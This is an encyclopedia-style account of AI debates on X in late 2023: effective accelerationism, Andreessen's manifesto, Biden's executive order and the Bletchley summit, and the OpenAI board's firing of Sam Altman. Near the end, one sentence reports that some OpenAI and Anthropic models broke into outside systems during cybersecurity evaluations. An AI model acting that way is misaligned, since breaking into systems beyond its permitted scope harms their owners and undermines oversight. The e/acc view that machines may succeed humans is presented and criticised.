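# AI Twitter in late 2023: the OpenAI board crisis and effective accelerationism

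## The camps on X in October 2023 and Andreessen's manifesto

"AI Twitter" is the usual name for the loose circle of researchers, founders, investors, writers and anonymous accounts who discuss artificial intelligence on X, which dropped the name Twitter in July 2023. In the last three months of that year, much of their public argument about how fast AI should advance and who should control it took place there. Several events drove the debate. On 16 October the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto. President Biden's executive order on AI and an international summit at Bletchley Park in England followed within three weeks. In November the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. In December Forbes named the man behind an anonymous account called "Beff Jezos".

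Many participants expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Much of their disagreement was about what would happen once it arrived.

### The camps

One camp feared existential risk, the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Its members reasoned that nobody yet knew how to make an AI system more capable than people pursue goals that people would endorse, and that if such a system went wrong, there might be no second chance. They compared their p(doom), each person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. Many came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways to do the most good. Opponents called them "doomers", or "decels" if they wanted to slow AI development.

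AI ethics researchers cared more about harm from systems already in use, such as biased decisions and surveillance, and about the power of the companies that ran them. Timnit Gebru was among the best known on X. Many of these researchers thought talk of extinction drew attention away from these harms, while people who feared extinction tended to think the ethicists were missing the larger danger. The host who introduced *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz*, an episode of the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution, called the rivalry between the two camps "unfortunate".

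Defenders of open-weight models, which people in 2023 usually called "open source", wanted anyone to be able to download a model's trained parameters. Meta had released Llama 2 this way in July, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, argued on X that the real danger was control of AI by a few companies. Whenever a leading laboratory asked for regulation, this camp suspected regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them.

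The fourth camp was effective accelerationism (e/acc, pronounced "ee-ack"), whose name is a play on effective altruism. Its members want AI and other technology developed as fast as possible and oppose regulating it. They often sided with the open-weight camp, but e/acc's founders had a much stranger argument, which started from physics.

### From thermodynamics to unrestricted AI

Four pseudonymous accounts, @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle, launched e/acc with a newsletter in May 2022. Jezos announced it on Twitter as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". Nadia Asparouhova collected some of the first replies in *Tech Strikes Back*, an essay in The New Atlantis. Several users asked what e/acc was, and the political scientist Samo Burja complained that accelerationism was now "just a buzzword". Burja was thinking of an older idea from the British philosopher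 Nick Land, who had described capitalism as an autonomous force that remakes society and might eventually leave humans behind. RealClearBooks' 2024 reprint of the essay quotes Gebru calling the newcomers "absolutely bonkers".

In a live audio session in March 2023, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Jezos told Andreessen how the group had formed. Jezos had worked in physics, made anonymous accounts, and met bayeslord in Twitter's audio rooms. "We started ripping on EAs and AI safety", Jezos said, and the group bonded over it.

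*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022), published on 10 July 2022, is the fullest statement of the doctrine, set out in point form. It begins with the physicist Jeremy England's work on "dissipative adaptation", the idea that matter under a steady flow of energy can rearrange itself to absorb and shed that energy better. Jezos and bayeslord conclude from this that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and turns it into entropy. In their account, life does this by copying itself, and intelligence does it faster because an intelligent creature can find and pursue resources.

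They then move up a level to companies and states, which they call "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. A market sends resources to whichever of these prove useful, so they consider capitalism "a form of intelligence". Regulators, they argue, work from crude models and partial information, and suppress variety. They cite a theorem of the biologist Ronald Fisher, by which a population's average fitness rises in proportion to the variance in fitness, and conclude that the free market should be left to find the uses of any new technology. Since they have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", they think the next step up may well be a machine. They therefore see accelerating AI as a way of following what they call the "will of the universe".

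Supporters also argue on safety grounds that many AGIs competing in a market would serve people better than a few under central control. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* bases this on a general claim about hierarchies, that if whoever is at the top is corrupt or badly informed, everything below fails too.

Jezos and bayeslord's physics is shaky. They cite a "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", which combines the names of three related but separate results. Crooks's theorem, in its simplest form, is $P_F(W)/P_R(-W)=e^{(W-\Delta F)/kT}$. The left side is the probability that a process takes in work $W$, divided by the probability that the reversed process gives it back. This ratio grows exponentially with the work wasted, $W-\Delta F$, where $\Delta F$ is the change in free energy, $T$ the temperature and $k$ a constant. So wasteful processes rarely run backwards. The theorem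 doesn't rank possible civilisations by how much energy they burn, and getting such a ranking from England's hypothesis about driven matter takes a lot of extrapolation.

Even if it did, the weakest step would still be the next one, from what physics tends to produce to what people ought to want. A reader commenting on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* illustrated this with a doctor who could treat your mother's cancer but declines on the grounds that it is the will of the universe for her nutrients to return to the ecosystem. The doctor's account of nitrogen cycling may be accurate, but it gives no reason to withhold treatment.

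The movement has two replies. Critics who have raised the objection in online forums report being told that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose. But if the outcome is fixed, nobody needs a movement to accelerate it, and if people can delay or redirect it, they need a reason not to. The founders, Jezos and bayeslord, give a better reply in their own text. They say there is no need to fear "zombie" intelligences that feel nothing, because conscious ones will outcompete them, and that insisting on the human form will one day look as parochial as putting the Earth at the centre of the cosmos. They offer no evidence that competition favours consciousness. Their reply offers a goal worth wanting, more conscious intelligence, but the value of that goal is an ethical premise that doesn't follow from thermodynamics.

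The claim about markets has a similar gap. Competition selects for whatever wins, and fitness in Fisher's theorem means success at reproducing. Competing AIs would look after people only as long as doing so helped them compete. That leaves the ordinary argument that regulators know too little and make costly mistakes. Free-market economists have argued this for decades without appealing to physics.

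Probably few people put "e/acc" in their profiles because of Crooks's theorem. The label spread as a joke and a sign of membership. Users added it to their display names and invented variants, and by September 2023 one was asking another to "name 10 e/acc forks", in a post that Studio Dirt reproduced. Others compared the tags to "pronouns for tech people". Jezos called e/acc "a memetic optimism virus" and, on another occasion, "not a cult". Asparouhova's essay describes the movement as an overdue answer to years of gloom in Silicon Valley. Its response to that gloom probably accounts for more of its appeal than its doctrine does.

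Investors gave effective accelerationism standing. Andreessen and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, both added the e/acc tag to their profiles. Tan defended it on X as "nonpartisan" and described himself as a moderate Democrat who wanted as much human abundance as possible. In *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), Xenogothic, an accelerationist of the older school, quoted Tan's post with delight, taking it as an admission that e/acc was "a centrist accelerationism".

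### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

Andreessen co-founded the browser company Netscape and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI companies. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), his 16 October essay on the firm's website, is about 5,200 words long and consists mostly of short declarations that begin "We believe". It keeps the e/acc case for markets but leaves out the thermodynamics.

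Andreessen opens with "We are being lied to" and says the lie is that technology ruins things. He argues that growth has only three sources: more people, more natural resources, and technology. Because populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, he says, technology is the only perpetual source. He thinks markets direct it better than planners can because knowledge is spread among buyers and sellers. Citing the economist William Nordhaus, he says inventors keep about 2 per cent of the value their technology creates, and concludes that innovation is "inherently philanthropic". That figure is an average over past technologies, so it can't show whether a particular new one does more harm than good. He wants to increase intelligence and energy together until goods cost almost nothing, and he thinks the human population could "quite easily" reach 50 billion.

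Andreessen takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land and endorses accelerationism by name. But the founders of e/acc were content for machines to succeed humans, while Andreessen insists that the machine "works for us" and that people will always be the masters of technology. He gives no argument for this, though it is the claim that people worried about existential risk dispute.

In the manifesto's most quoted passage on AI, Andreessen writes, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and calls the deaths that a blocked AI would have prevented "a form of murder". He is right that if AI would speed up cures, some people would die because of a delay, even though nobody can name them. But his claim about "any deceleration" also assumes that going faster saves more people than it kills, which is the point in dispute. Someone who puts p(doom) at 10 per cent can accept everything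 he says about cures and still want to wait. His reasoning would also seem to make releasing a lethal AI a form of murder.

In the section titled "The Enemy", Andreessen writes that "Our enemies are not bad people – but rather bad ideas". He says a "mass demoralization campaign" has run for six decades under names that include "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics", "risk management" and "trust and safety", the industry's term for the teams that deal with abuse on platforms. On X, this put people worried about extinction on the same side as ethics researchers, although the two groups strongly disliked each other. A few paragraphs later, Andreessen weakens his distinction between people and ideas by attributing resentment, bitterness and rage to those who hold the ideas. He also lists regulatory capture and monopolies as enemies, a position that defenders of open-weight models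 could agree with.

In place of footnotes, Andreessen lists 56 "patron saints". The X accounts @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord and @PessimistsArc come first because the list is alphabetical and the @ sign sorts ahead of letters. Even so, a leading investor had listed two anonymous posters alongside Adam Smith and John von Neumann. The list also includes Land, the Ayn Rand character John Galt, and Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian poet who founded Futurism and later co-wrote the Fascist Manifesto. Andreessen also paraphrases "a manifesto of a different time and place" without naming its author. Artefacts of Writing's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto revisited* (2025) traces the lines to Marinetti's 1909 manifesto and finds one substantive change. Marinetti wanted poetry to be a violent assault on the unknown, and Andreessen replaces poetry with technology.

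### The replies

In June 2023, four months before the manifesto, Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay of almost 7,000 words against limits on AI, which Fortune (2023) reported as an attack on the "thought police". He wrote that AI is "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology". The most direct challenge to his view of AI came on 13 June from Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who had interviewed him that February. Patel replied that it was "obviously false" that builders always have full control over what they make, and that Andreessen, as a programmer, ought to have known better. Anyone who has shipped software knows that programs do things their makers did not intend, and the same objection applies to the manifesto's line about masters of technology.

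Andreessen blocked Patel on X, though the date is uncertain. Patel's published critique is of the June essay, although the block is usually attributed to his criticism of the manifesto. We may not learn much about the argument from the block, since Andreessen blocked people freely. CNNMoney's *Being blocked by Marc Andreessen is the new cool* (2015) counted more than 1,700 tweets from users announcing that he had blocked them.

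In Fortune, Roberts (2023) called Andreessen an "expert provocateur" and thought the manifesto's style more notable than its substance. Meyer (2023), also in Fortune, made the stronger complaint in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Andreessen calls his philosophy "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy" and denies being a utopian. The text supports Meyer at least on politics, since it names socialism and "statism" as enemies and rejects a universal basic income. The political scientist Henry Farrell counted 113 uses of "We believe" and compared the essay to a creed. The description is fair, and it explains why the essay was hard to argue with, since Andreessen mostly states conclusions. NonZero Newsletter also criticized the "sweeping assertion" in both of his 2023 essays, but granted that they had real influence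 as motivational texts for accelerationists.

Some critics doubted that the philosophy mattered at all. Molly White, in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, treated both e/acc and effective altruism as a thin veneer over Silicon Valley's usual impulses. An investor in AI companies does stand to gain financially from light regulation, which is a reason to check his arguments carefully but doesn't show that any of them is wrong.

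Tobias Lütke of Shopify and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase were just as quick to praise the essay. In *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, Pethokoukis said he had not yet found a word in it he disagreed with. Andreessen also took questions from X users, which he and Horowitz answered on their firm's podcast (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023).

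Many readers agreed with much of the manifesto but objected that Andreessen allowed no exceptions. The statistician Nate Silver divided it into about 108 statements and agreed with 84 per cent of them, but objected to applying accelerationism to existential risk from AI. Techdirt's *New Year’s Message* (2023) found plenty to agree with, most of it obvious, and disclosed that Andreessen had blocked its author along with "tons of other journalists". The blogger at Jabberwocking thought Andreessen had made a conventional and correct case for progress "in the most annoying way possible".

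Altman spoke at a Wall Street Journal conference in California on 17 October, the day after the manifesto appeared. Like Andreessen, he promised abundance, and he named cheap intelligence and cheap energy as the two things that would most improve people's lives, nearly the same formula as Andreessen's. Jones (2023), in *Silicon Valley rushes to save the case for techno-optimism*, contrasted his appearance with what the headline called Andreessen's "hallucination of a manifesto". Altman differed from Andreessen on policy, having asked the US Senate in May to license the most powerful models. Accelerationists could see him as an ally or as the head of a company seeking regulatory capture, and many on X had to choose between those views a month later.

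### What survives of the posts

The manifesto is still on the a16z site, and an archived copy of the first e/acc newsletter dates from June 2022, but posts are less reliably preserved. Andreessen had already wiped his account once, in 2016, when Gizmodo found a single retweet left. Much of what is still easy to find from late 2023 is what journalists quoted, newsletter writers such as Mowshowitz pasted into their weekly round-ups, and volunteers transcribed from audio sessions. All of them picked posts that struck them, so the record leans towards the sharpest and the silliest, often without the replies. X had also ended free access to its data for researchers earlier that year, and there seems to be no systematic study of what people posted about AI in this quarter. It is often possible to establish who wrote what and roughly when, but any estimate of how many people agreed is mostly guesswork.

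## The dispute over Biden's executive order and the Bletchley summit

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two weeks after Andreessen's manifesto, and the British government's AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November. The order is about 20,000 words long, and people on X began arguing about it when some had only the White House's fact sheet to read.

### What the order required

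*Executive Order 14110* (2023), in the Federal Register, relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Companies developing the most powerful models had to tell the government about their training runs, their security for model weights (the trained parameters) and their safety test results. This applied to general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious security risk, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons or by evading human control through deception. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

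Until the Commerce Department wrote more precise criteria, companies had to report a model only if its training took more than $10^{26}$ operations, or $10^{23}$ for a model trained mainly on biological sequences. The usual estimate of training compute is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens, the word fragments that make up the training text. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens:

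$$6 \times (7\times10^{10}) \times (2\times10^{12}) = 8.4\times10^{23}$$

That is roughly 1/120 of the threshold. Meta would have needed about 240 trillion tokens to push a model of that size over it.

The threshold for clusters was $10^{20}$ operations per second, fast enough for a training run to reach $10^{26}$ operations in 11.6 days. People on X sometimes got these numbers wrong. Suhail Doshi, the founder of the image-generation company Playground AI, put the cluster threshold at about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which is about right, but gave the training threshold as 414 million chip-hours. Running 50,000 chips for 11.6 days takes only 14 million chip-hours. Doshi had apparently used the chip's speed for high-precision arithmetic, which is far slower than the lower-precision arithmetic that labs mostly use for training.

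Zvi Mowshowitz's *On the Executive Order* summed up the rest of the order as a demand for "a lot of reports, almost entirely from within the government".

### Did it ban open models?

Bindu Reddy, who runs Abacus.AI, posted that the order was "essentially banning fully open source models over 10B parameters", because developers had to report how they protected their weights. Mowshowitz quoted the post in a companion piece, *Reactions to the Executive Order*, and answered that somebody would have to send an email saying their protective measure was posting the weights on Torrent. The answer was flippant but a fair reading of the order, which asked developers to describe their security measures and set no minimum. A 10-billion-parameter model would also have had to be trained on about 1,700 trillion tokens before the reporting requirement applied.

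The order's provision on open weights gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public on their risks and benefits and report to the president. In *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani noted that the order contained no licensing or liability provisions, the two measures they thought most harmful to open release, and that every open model fell well below the threshold. On balance, they judged the order good news for openness. Because they favour open models and oppose licensing, their reading carries more weight than a similar one from someone who wanted a stricter order.

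The better critics worried about what would come next. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, accepted that the order "isn't currently stifling startups and open source" but thought it was a step in that direction, because "today's supercomputer is tomorrow's pocket watch" and reporting duties tend to grow. He was right about how fast computing would grow. By the same formula, training Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024 with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens, took $3.8\times10^{25}$ operations. In about a year, Meta's open models went from 1/120 of the threshold to more than a third of it.

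Critics were also right that some supporters wanted further restrictions. Mowshowitz, who thought the order mild, wrote that he would favour a later ban on open models too dangerous to give away, and that the point of the order was to lay the groundwork for limits on computing power. Anyone who opposed such limits had reason to object early. But Reddy had described what the order itself did, rather than predicting where it might lead.

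Ng and Jim Fan, a researcher at Nvidia, wanted governments to regulate applications, not the underlying models. Fan observed that someone could build a killing machine from a robot dog, a gun and an image-recognition model with fewer than 100 million parameters, far too small for any compute threshold to catch. Mowshowitz replied that once a developer publishes a capable model's weights, nobody can control its applications, and that policing every use would take far more surveillance than watching a few enormous training runs. Fan's example shows that a compute threshold can't be the only rule, but it leaves open how application rules would restrain someone who has downloaded the weights and ignores those rules.

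Much of the reaction was cruder. David Johnston wrote that the government had limited "the amount of Math you are allowed to do". Kevin Fischer called the order "a giant document written by OpenAI and a few others", and Doshi pledged at least $100,000 towards a lawsuit. Jack, a poster from the image-generation company Midjourney, called the e/acc response "totally unhinged", arguing that one report is nothing to a company spending $50 million on a training run. Mowshowitz included whatever reached him through his normal channels, so we can't tell from his collection which of these views was common.

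The NTIA, the Commerce Department agency responsible for the consultation, published the resulting report in July 2024. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, but recommended that the government keep the option to restrict them for future models.

### The regulatory capture argument

The charge of regulatory capture was already spreading on X before Biden signed the order. The argument is that complying with a rule often costs small companies about as much as large ones, so a rule that a large firm can easily afford can ruin a small one. Open-weight developers also can't control what people do with a model after downloading it, so a law that holds them responsible for misuse may stop them from releasing models.

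On 29 October Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on existential risk, asked LeCun on X for "arguments rather than acronyms" and said that "snark and corporate lobbying" could not refute the case for taking the risk seriously. LeCun answered that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were "the ones doing massive corporate lobbying at the moment", and that Tegmark, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were giving them ammunition. DailyAI preserved the exchange. Hinton and Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for their work on deep learning. According to NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering’ claim*, LeCun predicted that if open AI was "regulated out of existence", a few companies from the American West Coast and China would control the technology.

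Ng went further in an interview with the Australian Financial Review, saying that large companies that would rather not compete with open source were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" as a weapon for lobbyists. Hinton replied on X on 31 October that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat, which he called "a datapoint that does not fit this conspiracy theory" (quoted in Business Insider, *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight*, 2023).

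This is a good answer to Ng, since Hinton had left a job at one of the companies that supposedly stood to gain. It is a weaker answer to LeCun, who told Hinton that he and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to lock up research, which they could do even if they were sincere. LeCun wavered on how sincere the executives were. On X, he congratulated Meta for "not lying about AI existential risk", then wrote, as quoted in VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Hinton, Ng, LeCun, Bengio amp up x-risk debate*, that lying was "a big word that I haven't used" and that some of the leaders were genuinely worried, though wrong.

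Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of what LeCun had said. He distinguished present harms such as deepfakes from misuse by bad actors and from the longer-term problem of keeping AGI under control, and said that governments should not put off work on the long-term problem until "the eve of some of these dangerous things happening". That is a reason to start early, but it doesn't address the worry about who would write the rules, which Bengio came closer to addressing. In Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023), he said of LeCun's confidence that "he doesn't know — nobody knows", but he also ranked concentration of power as the second-biggest problem, after existential risk, and urged governments to listen to independent voices.

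There was some evidence for the charge. Altman had asked the Senate for licensing in May, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had also supported it. Licensing could well have kept competitors out. But the order didn't require licenses, and its main duty fell on companies training models larger than any yet built, which were likely to be the same big laboratories. Elon Musk defended this kind of rule in a reply to Ng, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2023), saying that the risk was giant clusters costing billions, "not some startup in a garage". Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's partner, still objected. In Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024), he called parts of the order "stunningly obviously regulatory capture", including its approach to open source, although the order only called for the consultation on that subject.

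The people making the accusation also had commercial interests. Meta was giving models away, and Andreessen Horowitz invested in start-ups that wanted to build on open ones. OpenAI's interest in licensing is not evidence about whether advanced AI could kill everyone, and even if it could, a particular licensing scheme might still be a bad one. Hinton's sarcastic suggestion on X, "Let's open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer", works as an argument only if models are, or will soon be, dangerous in the way that warheads are, which LeCun denied.

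### Open letters

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, published for the summit, collected more than 1,800 signatures. It conceded that people can abuse open models but said the same of proprietary ones, and argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. LeCun, Ng and an Andreessen Horowitz partner signed, but so did the ethics researchers Joy Buolamwini, Deborah Raji and Abeba Birhane. Openness appealed to people who otherwise wanted quite different things from government. The scrutiny argument is less convincing for models than for ordinary software. When outsiders find a flaw in software, its developers can fix it and send everyone the update. They can't recall model weights that people have already copied, and as Narayanan and his co-authors acknowledged, bad actors can remove a model's safety training.

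Andreessen Horowitz sent Biden its own letter, which Press Herald reported alongside other objections from start-ups. Tobias Lütke of Shopify, who had tweeted that "AI regulation is a terrible idea", signed it. The letter claimed that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem, the difficulty of explaining why a model produces its outputs. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, and John Carmack, a programmer who had signed the letter, later admitted on X that this claim was false.

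On the other side, Hinton, Bengio and 22 other experts had published a policy paper the week before, in which they asked companies and governments to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

### Bletchley

In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They promised to study the risks together and develop policies that could differ from country to country, but the declaration imposed no duties. A smaller group without China then discussed government testing of new models with ten companies. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the companies, which included Meta and Mistral, the main corporate advocates of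 open weights.

More than 100 civil society groups had already called the event a "missed opportunity" in a letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023) reports their complaint that the summit had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI" while a few corporations sought to shape the rules. Amnesty International UK pointed out that Sunak had promoted using AI to catch benefit fraud, a use with a record of discrimination. On X, Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, called belief in existential risk a "quasi-religious ideology" that Big Tech was using to strengthen its position.

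This was close to LeCun's accusation, but many of these critics wanted stricter regulation of the same companies. The declaration mentions bias, privacy and fairness, so the summit did not entirely ignore present harms. But its agenda for future work was about frontier models, and the complaint about who was included was harder to answer.

After the summit closed, Sunak interviewed Musk before an invited audience in London, and X carried the recording. Musk predicted that AI would eventually make work optional and compared government's role to a referee's. Sunak was deferential, and Musk owned both X and xAI, an AI company that had taken part in the summit. Musk's support for oversight was consistent with his years of warnings about AI, but the interview did little to reassure people who thought industry had too much influence.

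### What became of the order and the summits

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The summits after Bletchley focused less on safety and reached less agreement. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the communiqué, and Hassabis, in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), lamented that countries were cooperating less. At the Delhi summit a year later, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to the BBC's *Urgent research needed to tackle AI threats, says Google AI boss*.

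Parts of Biden's approach nevertheless came back. Trump's order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to the most advanced models, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* noted that some of its tasks resembled those in the 2023 order. Trump's order also stated that nothing in it authorised mandatory licensing. In July Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body to which laboratories would submit models up to 30 days before release. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) says the scheme would be voluntary at first and become formal once the tests had been shown to work. Critics had predicted a similar progression in 2023.

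The dispute over open weights had become more urgent by then. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), the Chinese model Kimi K3 matched the best American systems, and anyone could download its weights. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter from Nvidia, defended open release as a source of American strength.

OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed that some of their advanced models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. AI leaders were publishing manifestos that summer, including Hassabis's proposal, and Axios found that each described the danger differently and proposed a different remedy.

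## The firing and return of Sam Altman, as fought on X

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit closed, and agreed late on 21 November to take him back. The two sides negotiated in calls and text messages. Altman, his colleagues and their investors also argued their case publicly on X, where the board hardly responded.

The board could fire Altman because OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit's directors kept control when it set up a company in 2019 to raise money. Investors had no vote, including Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion. The bylaws let a majority of directors remove a colleague without warning or a formal meeting. Three directors had left earlier in 2023, leaving six: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and chairman; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo of Quora,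 the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner of a Georgetown University research centre. Sutskever and the outsiders had the four votes needed for a majority, but would have needed a fifth if the board had still had nine members.

### Five days of posts

OpenAI (2023) announced on its website that Altman was leaving because "he was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The notice gave no example. It named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive, and said Brockman would step down as chairman but stay at the company, though he quit within hours.

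In a mild first post, Altman wrote "i loved my time at openai". Brockman posted a timeline that night. He wrote that Sutskever had texted Altman on Thursday evening to arrange a call, fired him over video at noon on Friday, and told Brockman a few minutes later. He added that he and Altman were shocked and still trying to work out what had happened. People on X now had a detailed account from Altman and Brockman but only a single phrase from the directors who had removed them.

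Investors took Altman's side almost at once. Ron Conway called the firing a board coup and compared it to Apple's removal of Steve Jobs in 1985. Vinod Khosla, whose firm had invested in OpenAI, wanted Altman back and promised to support whatever he did next. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend*, a chronology published the Monday after the firing, describes "essentially all of VC, tech, founder, financial Twitter" as united against the board. Elon Musk was an exception. He posted that Sutskever had a good moral compass and would not have acted so drastically unless he thought it necessary, though Musk was by then running a competitor to OpenAI.

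Sutskever had defended the firing to staff on Friday. He accepted that people could call it a coup but said the board was doing its duty to the nonprofit's mission. After that the directors said nothing in public. *The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, says this was partly because they were counting on Murati to calm the staff and felt unable to reveal that she had given them some of their most detailed evidence.

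On Saturday Altman wrote "i love the openai team so much", and dozens of employees, including Murati, reposted it with a heart. On Sunday he went to the office to negotiate and posted a photograph of himself holding a visitor's badge, captioned "first and last time i ever wear one of these". By then Murati was trying to rehire him. That night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, who had called for AI development to slow down and put his p(doom) between 5 and 50 per cent.

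Just before midnight in California, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, posted that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. In his Friday post, he had promised commitment "to Mira and the team" and did not mention Altman. *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (Nadella, 2023) collects both posts. Employees then began posting the same sentence, "OpenAI is nothing without its people", and Altman answered many of them with hearts.

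About five hours after Nadella's announcement, Sutskever, the director who had told Altman he was fired, publicly turned against the decision. He posted, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," and Altman reposted it with three hearts.

### The staff letter

By Monday morning 505 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, about two-thirds, had signed a letter telling the directors to resign and reinstate Altman and Brockman. Later that day the organisers claimed around 650 signatures, and the count eventually reached about 745, or 97 per cent. The signatories complained that the board had never given written evidence for its allegations, and accused the directors of telling senior managers that the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". They wrote that they "may choose to resign" and go to Microsoft, which had promised jobs to all OpenAI employees.

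A threat to quit carries far more weight from several hundred employees than from one, but each employee has to guess what the rest will do. On Friday, someone willing to leave only if half the company left could not know whether that would happen. The hearts gave a first estimate. They took no effort to post, but they carried names, and the directors, Microsoft and the press could all see them accumulate. The repeated sentence on Sunday night gave another estimate and showed slightly more commitment. The letter then provided an actual count, and once two-thirds had signed, anyone waiting for half could see that enough colleagues had joined the threat.

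This visibility also makes the count hard to interpret. Colleagues could notice who had not posted a heart, and by the end only about 25 employees had not signed the letter. The letter is therefore good evidence that staff would not work under that board, but weaker evidence of what they thought of Altman.

The employees also had money at stake. OpenAI had been weeks away from completing a sale that would let them sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion, and Altman's departure put it in doubt. According to GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Microsoft estimated that hiring the whole staff and matching their pay and unvested shares would cost about $25 billion. That averages about $32 million per employee, though holdings were surely very unequal. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) put Sutskever's vested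 shares at $4 billion.

Some of the persuasion happened by phone. Business Insider reported in December 2023 that long-serving employees, who had the most equity, drafted the letter and began calling colleagues late on Sunday night to urge them to sign. One employee told the site that the threat to move to Microsoft was something of a bluff. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley later testified that the board had heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling staff to say "There's been an evil coup". Her account is second-hand, and she was on the losing side. Toner has said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman.

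The loyalty may still have been real. Employees could want their friend back, their shares to be worth something and their colleagues to stop calling, all at the same time. An outsider reading the hearts on X couldn't separate these motives, but most of the commentary treated the hearts as a vote on Altman's character.

### The campaign behind the posts

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker in April 2026 that Altman had worked from his house in San Francisco to organise his return to OpenAI. His helpers included Chris Lehane, a communications consultant, and Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb. Lehane encouraged him to fight on social media, and Chesky sent a journalist unflattering information about the board. Altman's affectionate lower-case posts were therefore part of a planned effort, even if he meant them. No published evidence shows that his advisers told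 employees what to post.

Altman and Nadella also worked on a public statement by text. It was probably the one Altman posted on 20 November, in which he wrote for both men that "satya and my top priority remains to ensure openai continues to thrive". Republic World's *OpenAI’s success is our top priority* reproduced the post, which also promised customers "continuity of operations". On X it looked like an ousted executive being gracious about his old company, but it also showed customers and staff that Microsoft stood behind Altman wherever he ended up.

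The court filings show that by Saturday evening, a full day before Nadella announced the jobs, Microsoft's lawyers had the papers ready for a new subsidiary called Microsoft RAI Inc., which they could file on Monday morning. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, described the plan in a message that Nadella forwarded to Altman, who replied "kk". Nadella testified that hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that losing them to a competitor would have been worse. Neither man much wanted to carry out the offer, but it helped Altman's side by giving staff somewhere to go.

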